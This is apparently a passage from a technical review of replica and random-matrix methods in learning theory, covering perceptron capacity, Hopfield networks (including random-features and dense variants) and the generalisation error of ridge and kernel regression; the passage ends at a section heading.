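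The perceptron resists this approach because it has two kinds of variables. Franchini and colleagues make them visible by writing the factor U(h) that each pattern contributes as a mixture of exponentials,

U(h) = ∫ e^(θh) ρ(θ) dθ, with ρ ≥ 0.

If ρ is Gaussian, this is the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation, though other choices also work. The perceptron becomes a network of two layers, one of N weights and one of P auxiliary variables θ, with Gaussian couplings only between the layers. Interpolation now leaves a remainder that is the product of two deviations, one for each layer's overlap. This product can have either sign, so dropping it no longer gives a bound.

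OpenAI's preprint *The free energy of the Ising random perceptron*, dated September 2026, overcomes this obstacle for a class of soft constraints. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the repository of such results in October. Franchini and colleagues explain that the correct value comes from maximising over the conjugate variables and then minimising over the overlaps, with any number of levels of symmetry breaking. They use a positive mixture of exponentials, which is convex in h and so cannot represent the step function of a strict condition h ≥ κ. They obtain the strict case by inserting the step into the finished formula.

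### Approximate message passing and the value 0.833

The proof for the Ising perceptron first has to locate the moving centre of the solution set. Approximate message passing does this with an explicit algorithm. It keeps an estimate mᵢ of the average value of each weight over all solutions, and a number n_μ for how strongly pattern μ pushes on the weights. It updates them in turn:

n_μ ← F((1/√N) Σᵢ x_μi mᵢ − d·n_μ),

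mᵢ ← tanh((1/√N) Σ_μ x_μi n_μ − b·mᵢ).

F(u) is the derivative of ln H((κ − u)/√(1 − q)), and b and d are constants given by the theory. Without the subtracted terms, each estimate's previous value would feed back into it through the patterns. Each pattern contributes feedback of size about 1/N, but the total over P = αN patterns does not vanish. The subtraction cancels this feedback, so the arguments of F and tanh stay Gaussian even though the estimates depend on the patterns.

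The variances of these Gaussians follow two equations as the algorithm proceeds:

q̂ ← α ∫ Dt F(√q·t)² and q ← ∫ Dz tanh²(√q̂·z).

At a fixed point, these are the saddle-point equations of the replica-symmetric calculation. The overlap q is now the mean square of the estimates mᵢ, which one can compute from a single training set.

Ding and Sun (2025) count solutions after fixing the first few rounds of the algorithm. When the patterns are Gaussian, fixing these rounds imposes linear conditions on the pattern matrix, so the matrix remains Gaussian. It also stops the centre from drifting. They count only solutions in a prescribed position relative to the estimates, which is enough for a lower bound and reduces the second average to an optimisation over one variable. They prove that solutions exist below 0.833 with a probability that does not vanish, provided that an explicit function of one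 variable has its maximum at zero. Later work by Changji Xu, and by Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun, raised this probability to nearly 1.

An upper bound has to count every solution. Huang therefore chooses the algorithm's final estimates (m, n) first, then draws patterns for which they are a fixed point. In this "planted" model, the expected number of solutions can be found by optimising over only two variables. Huang then shows that events that are exponentially unlikely in the planted model are also exponentially unlikely for ordinary random patterns, which requires the fixed point to be essentially unique. The upper bound matches the lower one, but it too depended on a numerical condition, that an explicit function of two variables is never positive.

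In July 2026 a computer-assisted proof verified both conditions and placed the capacity at zero margin between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The programs use ball arithmetic, which keeps a guaranteed error bound for every number. Huang's function is exactly zero at its maximum, so error bounds cannot settle its sign near that point. There, the proof instead shows that a suitable upper bound on the function is concave along every ray from the maximum. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work under one mathematician's supervision. Ball arithmetic does not check that the formulas themselves are correct. Cross-checks found two errors in the code, one of them when an independent 30-digit calculation gave a value outside an interval that was supposed to be certain. The final runs used the corrected code.

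### Which patterns do the proofs cover?

Krauth and Mézard considered patterns with entries of ±1, whereas the proofs start from Gaussian patterns. For weights of ±1, the central limit theorem applies equally well to every weight vector, because all the weights have the same magnitude. At N = 10,000, the Berry-Esseen bound on the error is about 0.006 for all 2ᴺ weight vectors. But the capacity depends on all the patterns jointly, so approximating each field accurately is not enough to determine it. Nakajima and Sun proved that the threshold is the same for all patterns with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, provided that large entries are at least as rare as for a Gaussian of some fixed variance. The value 0.833 therefore also holds for ±1 patterns.

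The 2026 verification covers only κ = 0. At other margins, Huang's upper bound still depends on numerical conditions that change with κ. More is known at small α, where there are few patterns. Talagrand proved the symmetric formula there for the strict condition h ≥ κ. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues (2021), in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, later proved it for a broad class of bounded factors U, again by conditioning on the steps of approximate message passing. For non-convex problems in general, researchers still use the replica method, as Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) do in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*.

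None of these capacity theorems gives the smallest number of errors when there are too many patterns to store. In *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, Györgyi studies this case on the sphere, where finding the minimum is NP-complete and the cost landscape becomes rough. Replica symmetry fails, so Györgyi uses Parisi's full hierarchy. The predicted error per pattern differs only slightly from that of the simpler, unstable solutions, but the distributions of overlaps and of the patterns' margins change considerably.

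## What happens when a memory network stores many patterns built from many features?

When a Hopfield network of N neurons stores a fixed number of patterns, the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation introduces one auxiliary field per pattern, and the saddle-point method can evaluate the integral over all the fields. When the network stores P = αN patterns, the number of fields grows in proportion to N. The patterns then interfere with one another, and recall breaks down at about 0.138N patterns.

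### Too many fields for a saddle point

A network that recalls pattern 1 perfectly has an overlap of about 1/√N with each of the other random patterns. The cost is −(N/2) times the sum of squared overlaps, so each of these patterns contributes about −½, which is negligible next to the −N/2 from pattern 1. But αN of them together contribute about −αN/2. They contribute the same amount in a random state, but a state that makes many of these small overlaps slightly larger than chance can lower its cost by an amount of order N. A saddle point that sets the fields of all the other patterns to zero leaves out this reduction.

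*High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) gives general conditions for approximating an integral of exp(−λf) over d variables. The integrand concentrates near the minimum of f only if d/λ tends to zero. Replacing it with a Gaussian requires the stronger condition that d²/λ tends to zero. When only the first condition holds, one can correct the logarithm of the integral with a series, and after L − 1 correction terms the error is of order d^(L+1)/λ^L.

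For the Hopfield network, d = P and λ is proportional to N. With a million neurons and 100 patterns, the Gaussian approximation gives ln Z to within about 0.01. With 10,000 patterns the error is about 100, which is too large for estimating Z itself but is only 0.0001 per neuron. At P = αN the error is of order α^(L+1)N for every L. This grows with N, so no fixed number of correction terms removes it. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem assumes a single minimum and bounded derivatives, while the Hopfield exponent has a minimum for every pattern.

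### Integrating out the other patterns

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) solved this problem in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* by keeping the field of the recalled pattern at its saddle point and integrating over the fields of all the other patterns. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* gives the steps of the calculation.

Take n replicas of the network, with states s¹, …, sⁿ. The recalled pattern gets one field m_a per replica, as before. For any other pattern ξ, the transformation introduces Gaussian variables z₁, …, zₙ and gives the factor

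∫ Dz₁⋯Dzₙ exp(√(β/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ Σ_a z_a sᵢᵃ).

The exponent is linear in the random signs ξᵢ, so one can average over each sign separately. This gives a product of hyperbolic cosines with small arguments, and ln cosh y ≈ y²/2 turns the product into

exp(½β Σ_ab z_a q_ab z_b), with q_ab = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢᵃsᵢᵇ.

This is the central limit theorem again, since it treats the overlaps of the replicas with a random pattern as jointly Gaussian. The relative error is of order 1/N for each pattern, so for αN patterns it changes ln E[Zⁿ] by a bounded amount, which vanishes after division by N. The remaining integral over the z's is Gaussian and equals [det(1 − βq)]^(−1/2), where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Together, the patterns that the network is not recalling contribute

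exp{−(αN/2) ln det(1 − βq)}.

The αN fields have disappeared. The exponent is N times a function of the n fields of the recalled pattern and the overlaps between replicas, so the saddle-point method works again.

Delta functions fix the overlaps q_ab. Under replica symmetry, their conjugate variables leave each neuron with the term ½αβ²r(Σ_a s_a)² in its exponent. A last Hubbard-Stratonovich field z makes this term linear, and what remains is a single neuron in the field m + √(αr)·z, measured in the direction that the recalled pattern requires. Letting n go to zero gives

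m = ∫ Dz tanh[β(m + √(αr)·z)],

q = ∫ Dz tanh²[β(m + √(αr)·z)],

r = q/(1 − C)², with C = β(1 − q).

m is the overlap with the recalled pattern, q is the overlap between two replicas, and αr is the variance of the disturbance from all the other patterns (the crosstalk). At α = 0 the first equation reduces to m = tanh(βm), the result for a fixed number of patterns.

### Feedback amplifies the crosstalk

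A much simpler calculation gives the crosstalk at the first step of recall. If the network starts exactly in pattern 1, the field on a neuron times the value the pattern requires is 1 plus crosstalk. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) shows that the crosstalk has the same distribution as a sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) independent random signs, here divided by N. By the central limit theorem, it is nearly Gaussian with variance α. The first update at zero temperature therefore flips a fraction Φ(−1/√α) of the neurons, where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian lies below u.

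Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, explains why this estimate does not give the capacity. Once some neurons have flipped, the state of the network depends on the other patterns, so the terms of the sum are no longer independent. If the overlap with one of these patterns is slightly positive, the pattern pushes the neurons towards itself. This raises the overlap by a fraction C of its value, where C is the average response of a neuron to a small additional field. The increase produces another push, and so on. The total amplification is 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C), and its square accounts for the denominator of r, (1 − C)².

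At zero temperature the three equations reduce to one:

x√(2α) = erf(x) − (2x/√π)·e^(−x²), with m = erf(x).

The error function erf(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable of variance ½ lies between −x and x. A fraction (1 − m)/2 of the neurons is wrong. A nonzero solution for x exists only up to the capacity α ≈ 0.1379, where x ≈ 1.51.

| Load α | Wrong after one step | Wrong in the final state |
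|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.1379 | 0.35% | 1.6% |

Feedback barely changes the error at α = 0.10 but more than quadruples it at capacity. Most of the increase comes from the noise, whose variance rises from 0.138 to 0.205, while the signal m falls only from 1 to 0.967. Above capacity, flipped neurons weaken the signal and strengthen the crosstalk until the recalled pattern is lost, and the equations' only solution is m = 0.

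The abstract of the 1987 paper gives the error below capacity as less than 1.5%. This differs only slightly from 1.6% because the error changes very fast near the end point. At α = 0.1377 it is already down to about 1.4%.

In simulations, the crosstalk looked Gaussian when the network recalled a pattern but not when recall failed. *Statics* describes a network of 30,000 neurons with α = 0.1 and temperature 1/β = 0.1. When the simulation started at an overlap of 0.9 with a pattern, the network recalled it and the crosstalk distribution had one peak. When it started at 0.1, recall failed and the distribution had two peaks. A likely cause of the two peaks is that each neuron's state feeds back to it through the symmetric couplings. This is consistent with the equations, because z describes the field without the neuron's own contribution.

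### What the capacity does and does not mean

Stored patterns are not always the states of lowest energy, even below capacity. At zero temperature, the energy per neuron, measured from the average over all states, is −m²/2 − α(r − 1)/2. The same equations have a spin-glass solution, in which the neurons freeze without favouring any pattern (m = 0 but q > 0). Its energy is −1/π − √(2α/π), which falls below −½, approximately the energy of a recalled pattern, at α ≈ 0.05. Above this load the recalled patterns are only local minima, but a network that starts close enough to one still ends up there. Dehghani gives an example with 18 patterns and 400 neurons (α = 0.045), in which the network completely recovered a pattern after 28% of its neurons were flipped.

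Error-free recall requires a much smaller load. The expected number of neurons that flip at the first step is N·Φ(−1/√α), which tends to zero only if P stays below about N/(2 ln N). For 10,000 neurons that is about 540 patterns, compared with 1,380 at capacity. Bovier and Gayrard report a rigorous version of this result, in which the stored patterns are exactly the states of lowest energy only if P is at most a constant times N/ln N.

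The capacity of 0.138 also assumes replica symmetry, which fails at very low temperatures. A negative entropy reveals the failure, as it does for the perceptron with weights of ±1. At capacity, the symmetric formula gives an entropy of −0.0014 per neuron for the recalled pattern and about −0.07 for the spin-glass state, a violation some fifty times larger. The small violation for the recalled pattern fits the judgement of Amit and colleagues, supported by their simulations, that symmetry breaking affects recall only very weakly. The corrected capacity is less certain. According to Györgyi, a calculation with up to two levels of symmetry breaking gave 0.1382, but another with Parisi's full hierarchy gave about 0.155.

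### What mathematicians have proved

The theory is well established when P/N tends to zero, where the free energy is that of the Curie-Weiss magnet. Agliari, Barra and colleagues list further results for this regime in *The infinite volume limit of the Hopfield neural networks*, including central limit theorems showing that small fluctuations of the overlaps are Gaussian.

For positive α, the only result in their list that holds at every load and temperature is that the free energy is self-averaging. Michel Talagrand proved the replica-symmetric formula for the whole high-temperature phase and part of the region beyond it. Bovier and Gayrard gave a second proof at small α that also describes the local fields. Each field has Gaussian fluctuations around its own mean, with the same variance for every neuron. The means are independent Gaussian variables, so the random term √(αr)·z in the replica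 calculation represents how they vary across neurons in a single large network.

Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* that, at zero temperature, stable memory states exist with probability tending to 1 for loads α up to 0.113. Their relation between load and error agrees with the replica result at small α.

Agliari and colleagues described even the existence of a limit for the free energy per neuron as an open problem at positive α. They interpolated between the two-layer form of the network, which the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation provides, and a combination of two simpler magnets. This let them prove that the limit exists and equals the replica-symmetric formula if the order parameters stop fluctuating as N grows. That one explicit assumption replaces the unproved steps of the replica method.

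### Patterns built from features

So far the patterns have been independent of one another. Real data have shared structure. Photographs of faces, for example, differ mostly in how they combine a limited set of elements. Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, build each pattern from D random vectors f₁, …, f_D with entries ±1:

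ξ_μi = sign(Σ_k c_μk f_ki/√D),

where the coefficients c_μk are independent Gaussians. They call the vectors f_k features. In this model a feature is therefore a whole vector of N entries, not one coordinate of a pattern. The network stores the patterns as usual and has no direct access to the features or the coefficients. P, N and D grow together with fixed ratios α = P/N and D/N.

The calculation needs the overlaps with the features, u_k = (1/N) Σᵢ f_ki sᵢ, as well as those with the patterns. By Gaussian equivalence, which treats the sign of a mixture as a linear mixture plus independent noise, the linear part accounts for 2/π ≈ 64% of the variance of a pattern entry. If no feature or pattern has a large overlap with the network, √N times the replicas' overlaps with a pattern is jointly Gaussian with covariance

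(1 − 2/π)q_ab + (2/π)p_ab, where p_ab = (N/D) Σ_k u_kᵃu_kᵇ.

The new order parameter p measures how similarly two replicas align with the features. When D is very large, p equals q, the covariance becomes q_ab, and the model reduces to the ordinary Hopfield network. To study the recall of one feature, Negri and colleagues separate its overlap from the sum in p. Under replica symmetry, eight order parameters then remain: this overlap, q, the diagonal and off-diagonal values of p, and their four conjugate variables. Studying the recall of a pattern requires nine order parameters.

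### The network begins to recall features

When the network stores very many patterns, the features become memories too. The coupling between neurons i and j is proportional to the average of ξ_μi·ξ_μj over the patterns. For Gaussian coefficients, this average tends to (2/π) arcsin(ρ), where ρ = (1/D) Σ_k f_ki f_kj. Since ρ is small when D is large, the arcsine is nearly equal to ρ, and the couplings are those of a Hopfield network that stores the D features. The known Hopfield capacity therefore applies, and the network can recall the features if D is below about 0.138N.

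A finite number of patterns adds sampling noise. Starting the network in one feature and computing the field at the first step gives

noise variance/signal² ≈ D/N + (π/2)·D/P + (π²/4)·D²/(NP).

The first term is crosstalk from the other features, and the other two decrease as the number of patterns grows. As in the ordinary network, feedback then amplifies the noise. For D = 0.03N, the replica-symmetric equations at zero temperature give a transition at α ≈ 0.37, or about 12 patterns per feature. When D/N is very small, about nine patterns per feature are enough. At D = 0.03N and N = 32,000, there are 960 features and the transition occurs at nearly 12,000 patterns. Each pattern has an overlap of only about 0.03 with any one feature.

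The phase diagram at zero temperature has three regions. At low α the network recalls its patterns, and at high α it recalls the features, provided D is below 0.138N. In the spin-glass region between the two, it recalls neither. The feature overlap jumps at the upper boundary of this region. Negri and colleagues found that the theory agrees very well with simulations of 4,000 to 32,000 neurons at D = 0.03N.

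The theory is less accurate for patterns. The predicted capacity for patterns falls from 0.138N towards zero as D/N decreases, because patterns built from fewer features are more strongly correlated. In simulations with 2,000 neurons, recall failed at loads below the predicted capacity, and the discrepancy was largest at small D/N. The entropy of the replica-symmetric solution is also most negative there, which may be a sign of replica symmetry breaking.

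### Unseen mixtures

A Hopfield network has local minima that mix an odd number of its memories. These mixtures are errors when the memories are patterns, but when the memories are features, each mixture is a possible pattern. Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) studied patterns that each combine only L features, with coefficients of ±1, in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*. In simulations with 32,000 neurons, the stored patterns were stable at low α and became unstable as α grew. The features then became stable. At still higher α, the stored patterns became stable again, and so did mixtures that the network had never stored.

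The new mixtures show that the second return has a different cause from the first. At low α the couplings preserve individual patterns, but at high α they preserve the features and therefore every mixture of L features. A pattern can then be stable whether or not the network has stored it.

Larger mixtures are more fragile. In a mixture of three features with equal weights, the features' values at a neuron add up to ±1 or ±3, and crosstalk most easily flips the neurons where the sum is ±1. Kalaj and colleagues estimate the crosstalk at about √(LD/N) on this scale. D can therefore grow in proportion to N if L is fixed, but only in proportion to √N if every pattern mixes all D features. Simulations confirm both rules. In the limit of many patterns, the zero-temperature equations of the ordinary Hopfield network give a maximum D of about 0.030N for mixtures of three features and 0.016N for mixtures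 of five. In mixtures of an even number of features, the values can cancel at a neuron, and these mixtures are unstable.

The replica calculation predicts the transitions for three, five and seven features well, even though it assumes that the stored patterns mix all D features, while those in the simulations mix only a few. No one has yet explained this agreement. The simulations also test generalisation only in a limited sense, because they start the network in the mixture or feature whose stability they examine. They do not measure how far from that state the network can start and still return to it. From a random start, the network most likely ends in a spin-glass state.

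The 2026 thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* proposes that memorisation and generalisation arise from the same mechanism, the formation of basins of attraction. The random-features network is a solvable example, since one storage rule produces the basins for both. The thesis extends the idea to generative models, including ones without an energy function.

### Dense Hopfield networks

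A network of N neurons can store many more patterns if the neurons interact in groups of p instead of in pairs. The energy then contains the p-th powers of the overlaps instead of their squares, and a pattern with overlap u exerts a field proportional to u^(p−1) on each neuron. For a pattern that the network is not recalling, u is about 1/√N, so the pattern contributes a term of order 1/N^(p−1) to the noise variance. The network can therefore store on the order of N^(p−1) patterns.

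Gardner solved this dense Hopfield network with the replica method. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, restate Gardner's equations. With the load γ = p!·P/N^(p−1), the field on a neuron is

p·m^(p−1) + √(γp·q^(p−1))·z.

When neurons interact in groups of p ≥ 3, the noise has no factor 1/(1 − C)². With pair interactions, another pattern with overlap u produces a field proportional to u, which feeds a fixed fraction of u back into the overlap. With groups of three, the field is proportional to u². Since u is about 1/√N, the fraction fed back vanishes as N grows, so this feedback disappears. A neuron's earlier state still acts back on it, but *Sequential Retrieval in Dense Associative Memory* (2026) finds that averaging over separate output patterns removes this feedback too in networks that recall patterns in sequence.

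For p = 3 at zero temperature, the replica-symmetric equations give a capacity of about 0.126N² patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons could hold 126,000 patterns, compared with 138 for p = 2, although about 8% of the neurons would be wrong at that limit. It would need about 166 million couplings instead of half a million. It would store 0.76 pattern entries per coupling instead of 0.28, so most of the gain in capacity comes from the additional couplings.

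Dense networks can also learn from examples. In Thériault and Tantari's model, a teacher network with a single hidden pattern generates P noisy examples, and a student has to infer the pattern from them. By Bayes' rule, the student's distribution over possible patterns is that of a dense Hopfield network whose stored memories are the examples. The student can align with the examples if they are close to the hidden pattern. Even if each example is nearly unrelated to the pattern, the student can still infer it by combining weak evidence from very many examples. Thériault and Tantari find that when student and teacher have the same p and temperature, this second kind of learning begins exactly where a network with random memories would enter its spin-glass phase.

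Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, store patterns that form groups within groups, and ask when a dense network reconstructs a group's prototype instead of its individual members. They argue that exceeding the storage capacity is not enough to explain why this happens. The random-features network supports this claim, since at D = 0.03N it loses its patterns well before it gains the features. Thériault, in the thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (academic year 2024/2025), finds several such stages in a related two-layer network, where the student learns the teacher's weights in increasing detail as the number of examples grows if those weights are correlated.

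## How does averaging over random matrices predict the error of regression?

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and its usual loss, the squared error, is quadratic in the weights. With Gaussian features, every integral in the replica calculation is therefore Gaussian. The best weights also have an explicit formula in terms of the patterns' covariance matrix, so we can check the replica result independently with random matrix theory.

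### One equation for the effective ridge

Let a teacher supply labels y = w*·x/√N plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Ridge regression chooses the student's weights by minimising

E(w) = ½ Σ_μ (y^μ − w·x^μ/√N)² + ½αλ|w|².

The second term penalises long weight vectors, and its strength λ is called the ridge. The features are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance matrix C has eigenvalues η_i. If we use the eigenvectors of C as coordinates, the features are independent with variances η_i. The partition function is

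Z = ∫ dw exp(−βE(w)),

which concentrates on the best weights as β → ∞. The cost is convex with a single minimum, so replica symmetry is a safe assumption here.

Now take n replicas. The error of replica a on one pattern, e_a = y − wᵃ·x/√N, is exactly Gaussian. As for the perceptron, a Hubbard-Stratonovich field t splits it into a shared part and an individual part,

e_a = √M·t + √V·z_a,

with variances M and V. At fixed t, averaging exp(−βe_a²/2) over z_a gives

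(1 + χ)^(−1/2) exp(−βMt²/(2(1 + χ))), with χ = βV.

As β → ∞, V shrinks like 1/β and χ stays finite. Averaging weakens each pattern's influence on the weights by a factor of 1 + χ.

Delta functions and a second Hubbard-Stratonovich field then separate the weights. The ridge holds weight i in place with stiffness αλ, and the patterns add αη_i/(1 + χ), so the weight fluctuates with variance 1/[βα(λ + η_i/(1 + χ))]. These fluctuations are what produce V, which gives

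χ = (1/P) Σ η_i/(λ + η_i/(1 + χ)).

Writing κ = λ(1 + χ) turns this into

λ = κ[1 − (1/P) Σ η_i/(η_i + κ)].

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives the same equation using conjugate variables in place of the second field. Its λ and κ are P times the ones here.

The number κ is the effective ridge. With P patterns, the student's average weight in direction i is η_i/(η_i + κ) times the teacher's. With unlimited data, the factor would be η_i/(η_i + λ), so a finite training set acts like a stronger ridge. The fraction η_i/(η_i + κ) measures how much of direction i the student has learned, and the sum of these fractions is the effective number of learned directions. Dividing this sum by P gives the share of the data used to learn them. The bracket is the remaining share, and κ equals λ divided by it.

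If λ = 0 and there are more features than patterns, κ is positive and takes the value that makes the effective number of learned directions exactly P. For example, with infinitely many features, η_i = 1/i² and P = 100, the equation gives κ ≈ 0.00024. The student then learns direction 1 almost completely, direction 64 by half, direction 100 by 29% and direction 500 by 1.6%. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) summarises the ridgeless case as learning the P directions with the largest eigenvalues, which is a good rule of thumb, although the cut-off is gradual.

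### From the effective ridge to the test error

At the saddle point, the student's weights behave like

w_i = [η_i/(η_i + κ)] · [w_i* + √(M/(αη_i))·z_i],

with independent standard Gaussian z_i. The random term is proportional to √M because the student's errors in all the other directions look like noise when it learns direction i. As β → ∞, M becomes the mean squared error on a new noisy label, so it appears on both sides of its own equation:

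M = σ² + B + γM, where

B = (1/N) Σ η_i w_i*² [κ/(η_i + κ)]² and γ = (1/P) Σ [η_i/(η_i + κ)]².

B is the error due to shrinking the weights, and γ measures how strongly the existing error feeds back into the weights. Solving for M and subtracting the label noise, which no student can predict, gives

excess error = (B + γσ²)/(1 − γ).

### The same equation from the resolvent

The sample covariance matrix is Ĉ = (1/P) Σ_μ x^μ(x^μ)ᵀ. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the best weights directly:

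w/√N = G · (1/P) Σ_μ y^μx^μ, with G = (Ĉ + λ)⁻¹.

G is called the resolvent of Ĉ. To find its typical value, remove one pattern x and let G₋ be the resolvent without it. A standard formula for changing a matrix by a single pattern gives

Gx = G₋x/(1 + xᵀG₋x/P).

The removed pattern is independent of G₋. The quantity xᵀG₋x/P therefore adds up contributions from many features and stays close to its mean, g = Tr(CG)/P, which is the same for every pattern. Summing over the patterns gives ĈG ≈ CG/(1 + g). Since (Ĉ + λ)G is the identity matrix, it follows that

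G ≈ (κ/λ)(C + κ)⁻¹, with κ = λ(1 + g).

Inserting this into the definition of g reproduces the equation for κ, with g in place of χ. The two derivations therefore agree, and this one uses neither replicas nor the limit n → 0. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) gives a third derivation. It treats the sample covariance as the true covariance multiplied by random noise, and uses a tool from free probability, the theory of large random matrices, to show that the noise rescales the ridge from λ to κ.

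Removing a pattern also explains the gap between training and test error. Putting the pattern back into the training set divides the student's error on it by 1 + g = κ/λ. Hence

training error = (λ/κ)² M.

The ratio κ/λ is approximately 1/(1 − Tr(ĈG)/P), which depends only on the training patterns. One can therefore estimate the test error without a test set. This method is called generalised cross-validation. Atanasov and colleagues report that it accurately predicted how test error falls with more data in kernel regression based on a pretrained network.

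### The Marchenko-Pastur law

If every η_i is 1, the equation for κ is quadratic, and its positive solution is

κ = ½[λ + 1/α − 1 + √((λ + 1/α − 1)² + 4λ)].

The normalised trace of the resolvent, (1/N) Tr G = κ/(λ(1 + κ)), contains the whole distribution of the eigenvalues of Ĉ. It is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s. Letting λ approach −s from just off the real axis, and dividing the size of the imaginary part by π, gives their density,

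ρ(s) = α√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋))/(2πs), with s± = (1 ± 1/√α)².

For α < 1 there is also a spike at s = 0 of weight 1 − α, because P < N patterns cannot span N dimensions. The full distribution is the Marchenko-Pastur law. With twice as many patterns as features, the sample variances range from 0.09 to 2.9, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) gives another derivation of the law, using replicas.

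### Why more data can increase the error

Now let the ridge go to zero, and let the teacher's weights have length √N, so that the noise-free labels have variance 1. For α < 1, many weight vectors fit the training set perfectly, and the vanishing ridge selects the shortest. The effective ridge tends to 1/α − 1 and γ to α. For α > 1, κ tends to 0 and γ to 1/α. The excess error is therefore

(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

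The table gives values for σ² = 0.1.

| α | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Ĉ | Excess error, no ridge | Excess error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Without a ridge, the error falls to 0.53 at α ≈ 0.68, rises to infinity at α = 1, and then falls again. This shape is called double descent. With 1,000 features, a student trained on 900 patterns does worse than one trained on 680, and no better than one that always predicts zero. The error returns to 0.53 at about 1,190 patterns.

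Small eigenvalues cause the peak. If the patterns hardly vary along some direction, the student has to infer the weight along it from tiny differences between patterns, and label noise badly distorts the estimate. A direction with sample variance s contributes noise in proportion to 1/s. At α = 1.1 the average of s is 1, but the average of 1/s is 11, and multiplying that by σ²/α gives the error of 1.0. At α = 1 the eigenvalues extend down to zero and the average of 1/s is infinite.

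When α is well below 1, the eigenvalues that are exactly zero do not amplify the noise, because the shortest solution puts no weight on their directions. Their only effect is that the student cannot learn the teacher's components along those directions, which accounts for the term 1 − α. The non-zero eigenvalues move away from zero as α decreases, so the noise again adds little to the error.

For Gaussian features and P > N + 1, the limiting result can be checked against an exact formula from classical statistics, which gives a ridgeless excess error of σ²N/(P − N − 1) at any size. With 100 features and 110 patterns, the error is 1.11, compared with the limiting value of 1.0. With 1,000 features and 1,100 patterns, it is 1.01.

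A ridge removes the divergence by replacing 1/s with s/(s + λ)². Canatar and colleagues find that the best ridge satisfies αλ = σ² for any number of patterns. This follows from Bayes' rule, because with this ridge the cost divided by σ² is minus the logarithm of the posterior for a teacher whose weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1. The error then falls steadily as data accumulate.

### Kernel regression

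Under mild conditions, the similarity K(x, x′) that a kernel assigns to two inputs has an expansion

K(x, x′) = Σ η_i φ_i(x)φ_i(x′),

where the functions φ_i are uncorrelated with each other over the data and have mean square 1. Kernel ridge regression is therefore linear ridge regression on the features √η_i·φ_i(x), often infinitely many of them. The formulas carry over if p_i, the part of the labels' variance that comes from φ_i, replaces η_i w_i*²/N. As Clark and Sompolinsky recount, the replica method gave the first general formula for this error, and other derivations followed.

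The Gaussian step is now an approximation. The student's error on a new input is a sum of many terms that are uncorrelated but not independent, since all of them depend on the same x. Canatar and colleagues treat the sum as Gaussian and justify this by comparison with experiments:

- **Gaussian features.** With 800 independent features and 15 trials per point, the simulated errors followed the predicted curves, including the peak at α = 1.
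- **Handwritten digits.** They used the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network to tell 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, with 50 trials. The theory matched both learning curves. The two tasks have very similar eigenvalues, but the labels of the easier one (0s and 1s) depend more on the functions with large η_i.
- **Digits and photographs.** A kernel that decays with the distance between images, with a ridge of 0.01 in their units, gave close agreement on the data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10 over 160 trials. Adding label noise of variance 0.5 produced a peak.
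- **A trained network.** A two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units learned a linear function of 25 inputs. Its error followed the theory up to a certain number of patterns and then departed from it, because the network's width was finite.

These fits are impressive for a theory without adjustable parameters, but they are not forecasts, because Canatar and colleagues computed the η_i and p_i for the images from the whole data set, including the test images and their labels. Generalised cross-validation avoids this problem. The comparison with the trained network also covers only networks so wide that training barely changes their kernel.

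Many kernels have a long tail of small eigenvalues, which makes the peak lower. For η_i far below κ, η_i/(η_i + κ) is about η_i/κ. Moving these terms to the other side of the equation for κ gives

λ + (1/P) Σ_tail η_i ≈ κ[1 − (1/P) Σ_rest η_i/(η_i + κ)],

so the tail acts as an additional ridge even when λ = 0. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) proves a version of this by showing that the tail's part of the kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity.

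The labels may also depend on functions that the student cannot yet learn, and these act as noise. In one simulation by Canatar and colleagues, the kernel used only 800 of 960 features. The other 160 contributed 0.2 to the variance of the labels, and the error peaked although the labels contained no noise.

Both effects occur when the inputs lie on a sphere in D dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between them. The student learns the linear part of the target when P is of order D, and then the quadratic part when P is of order D²/2. For D = 100, these stages involve 100 and 5,049 functions. All the eigenvalues within a stage are equal, so the error follows the formula for equal η_i, with the functions from later stages adding to both the ridge and the noise. The error can peak once in each stage, so the learning curve can have several peaks.

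### What the proofs require of the features

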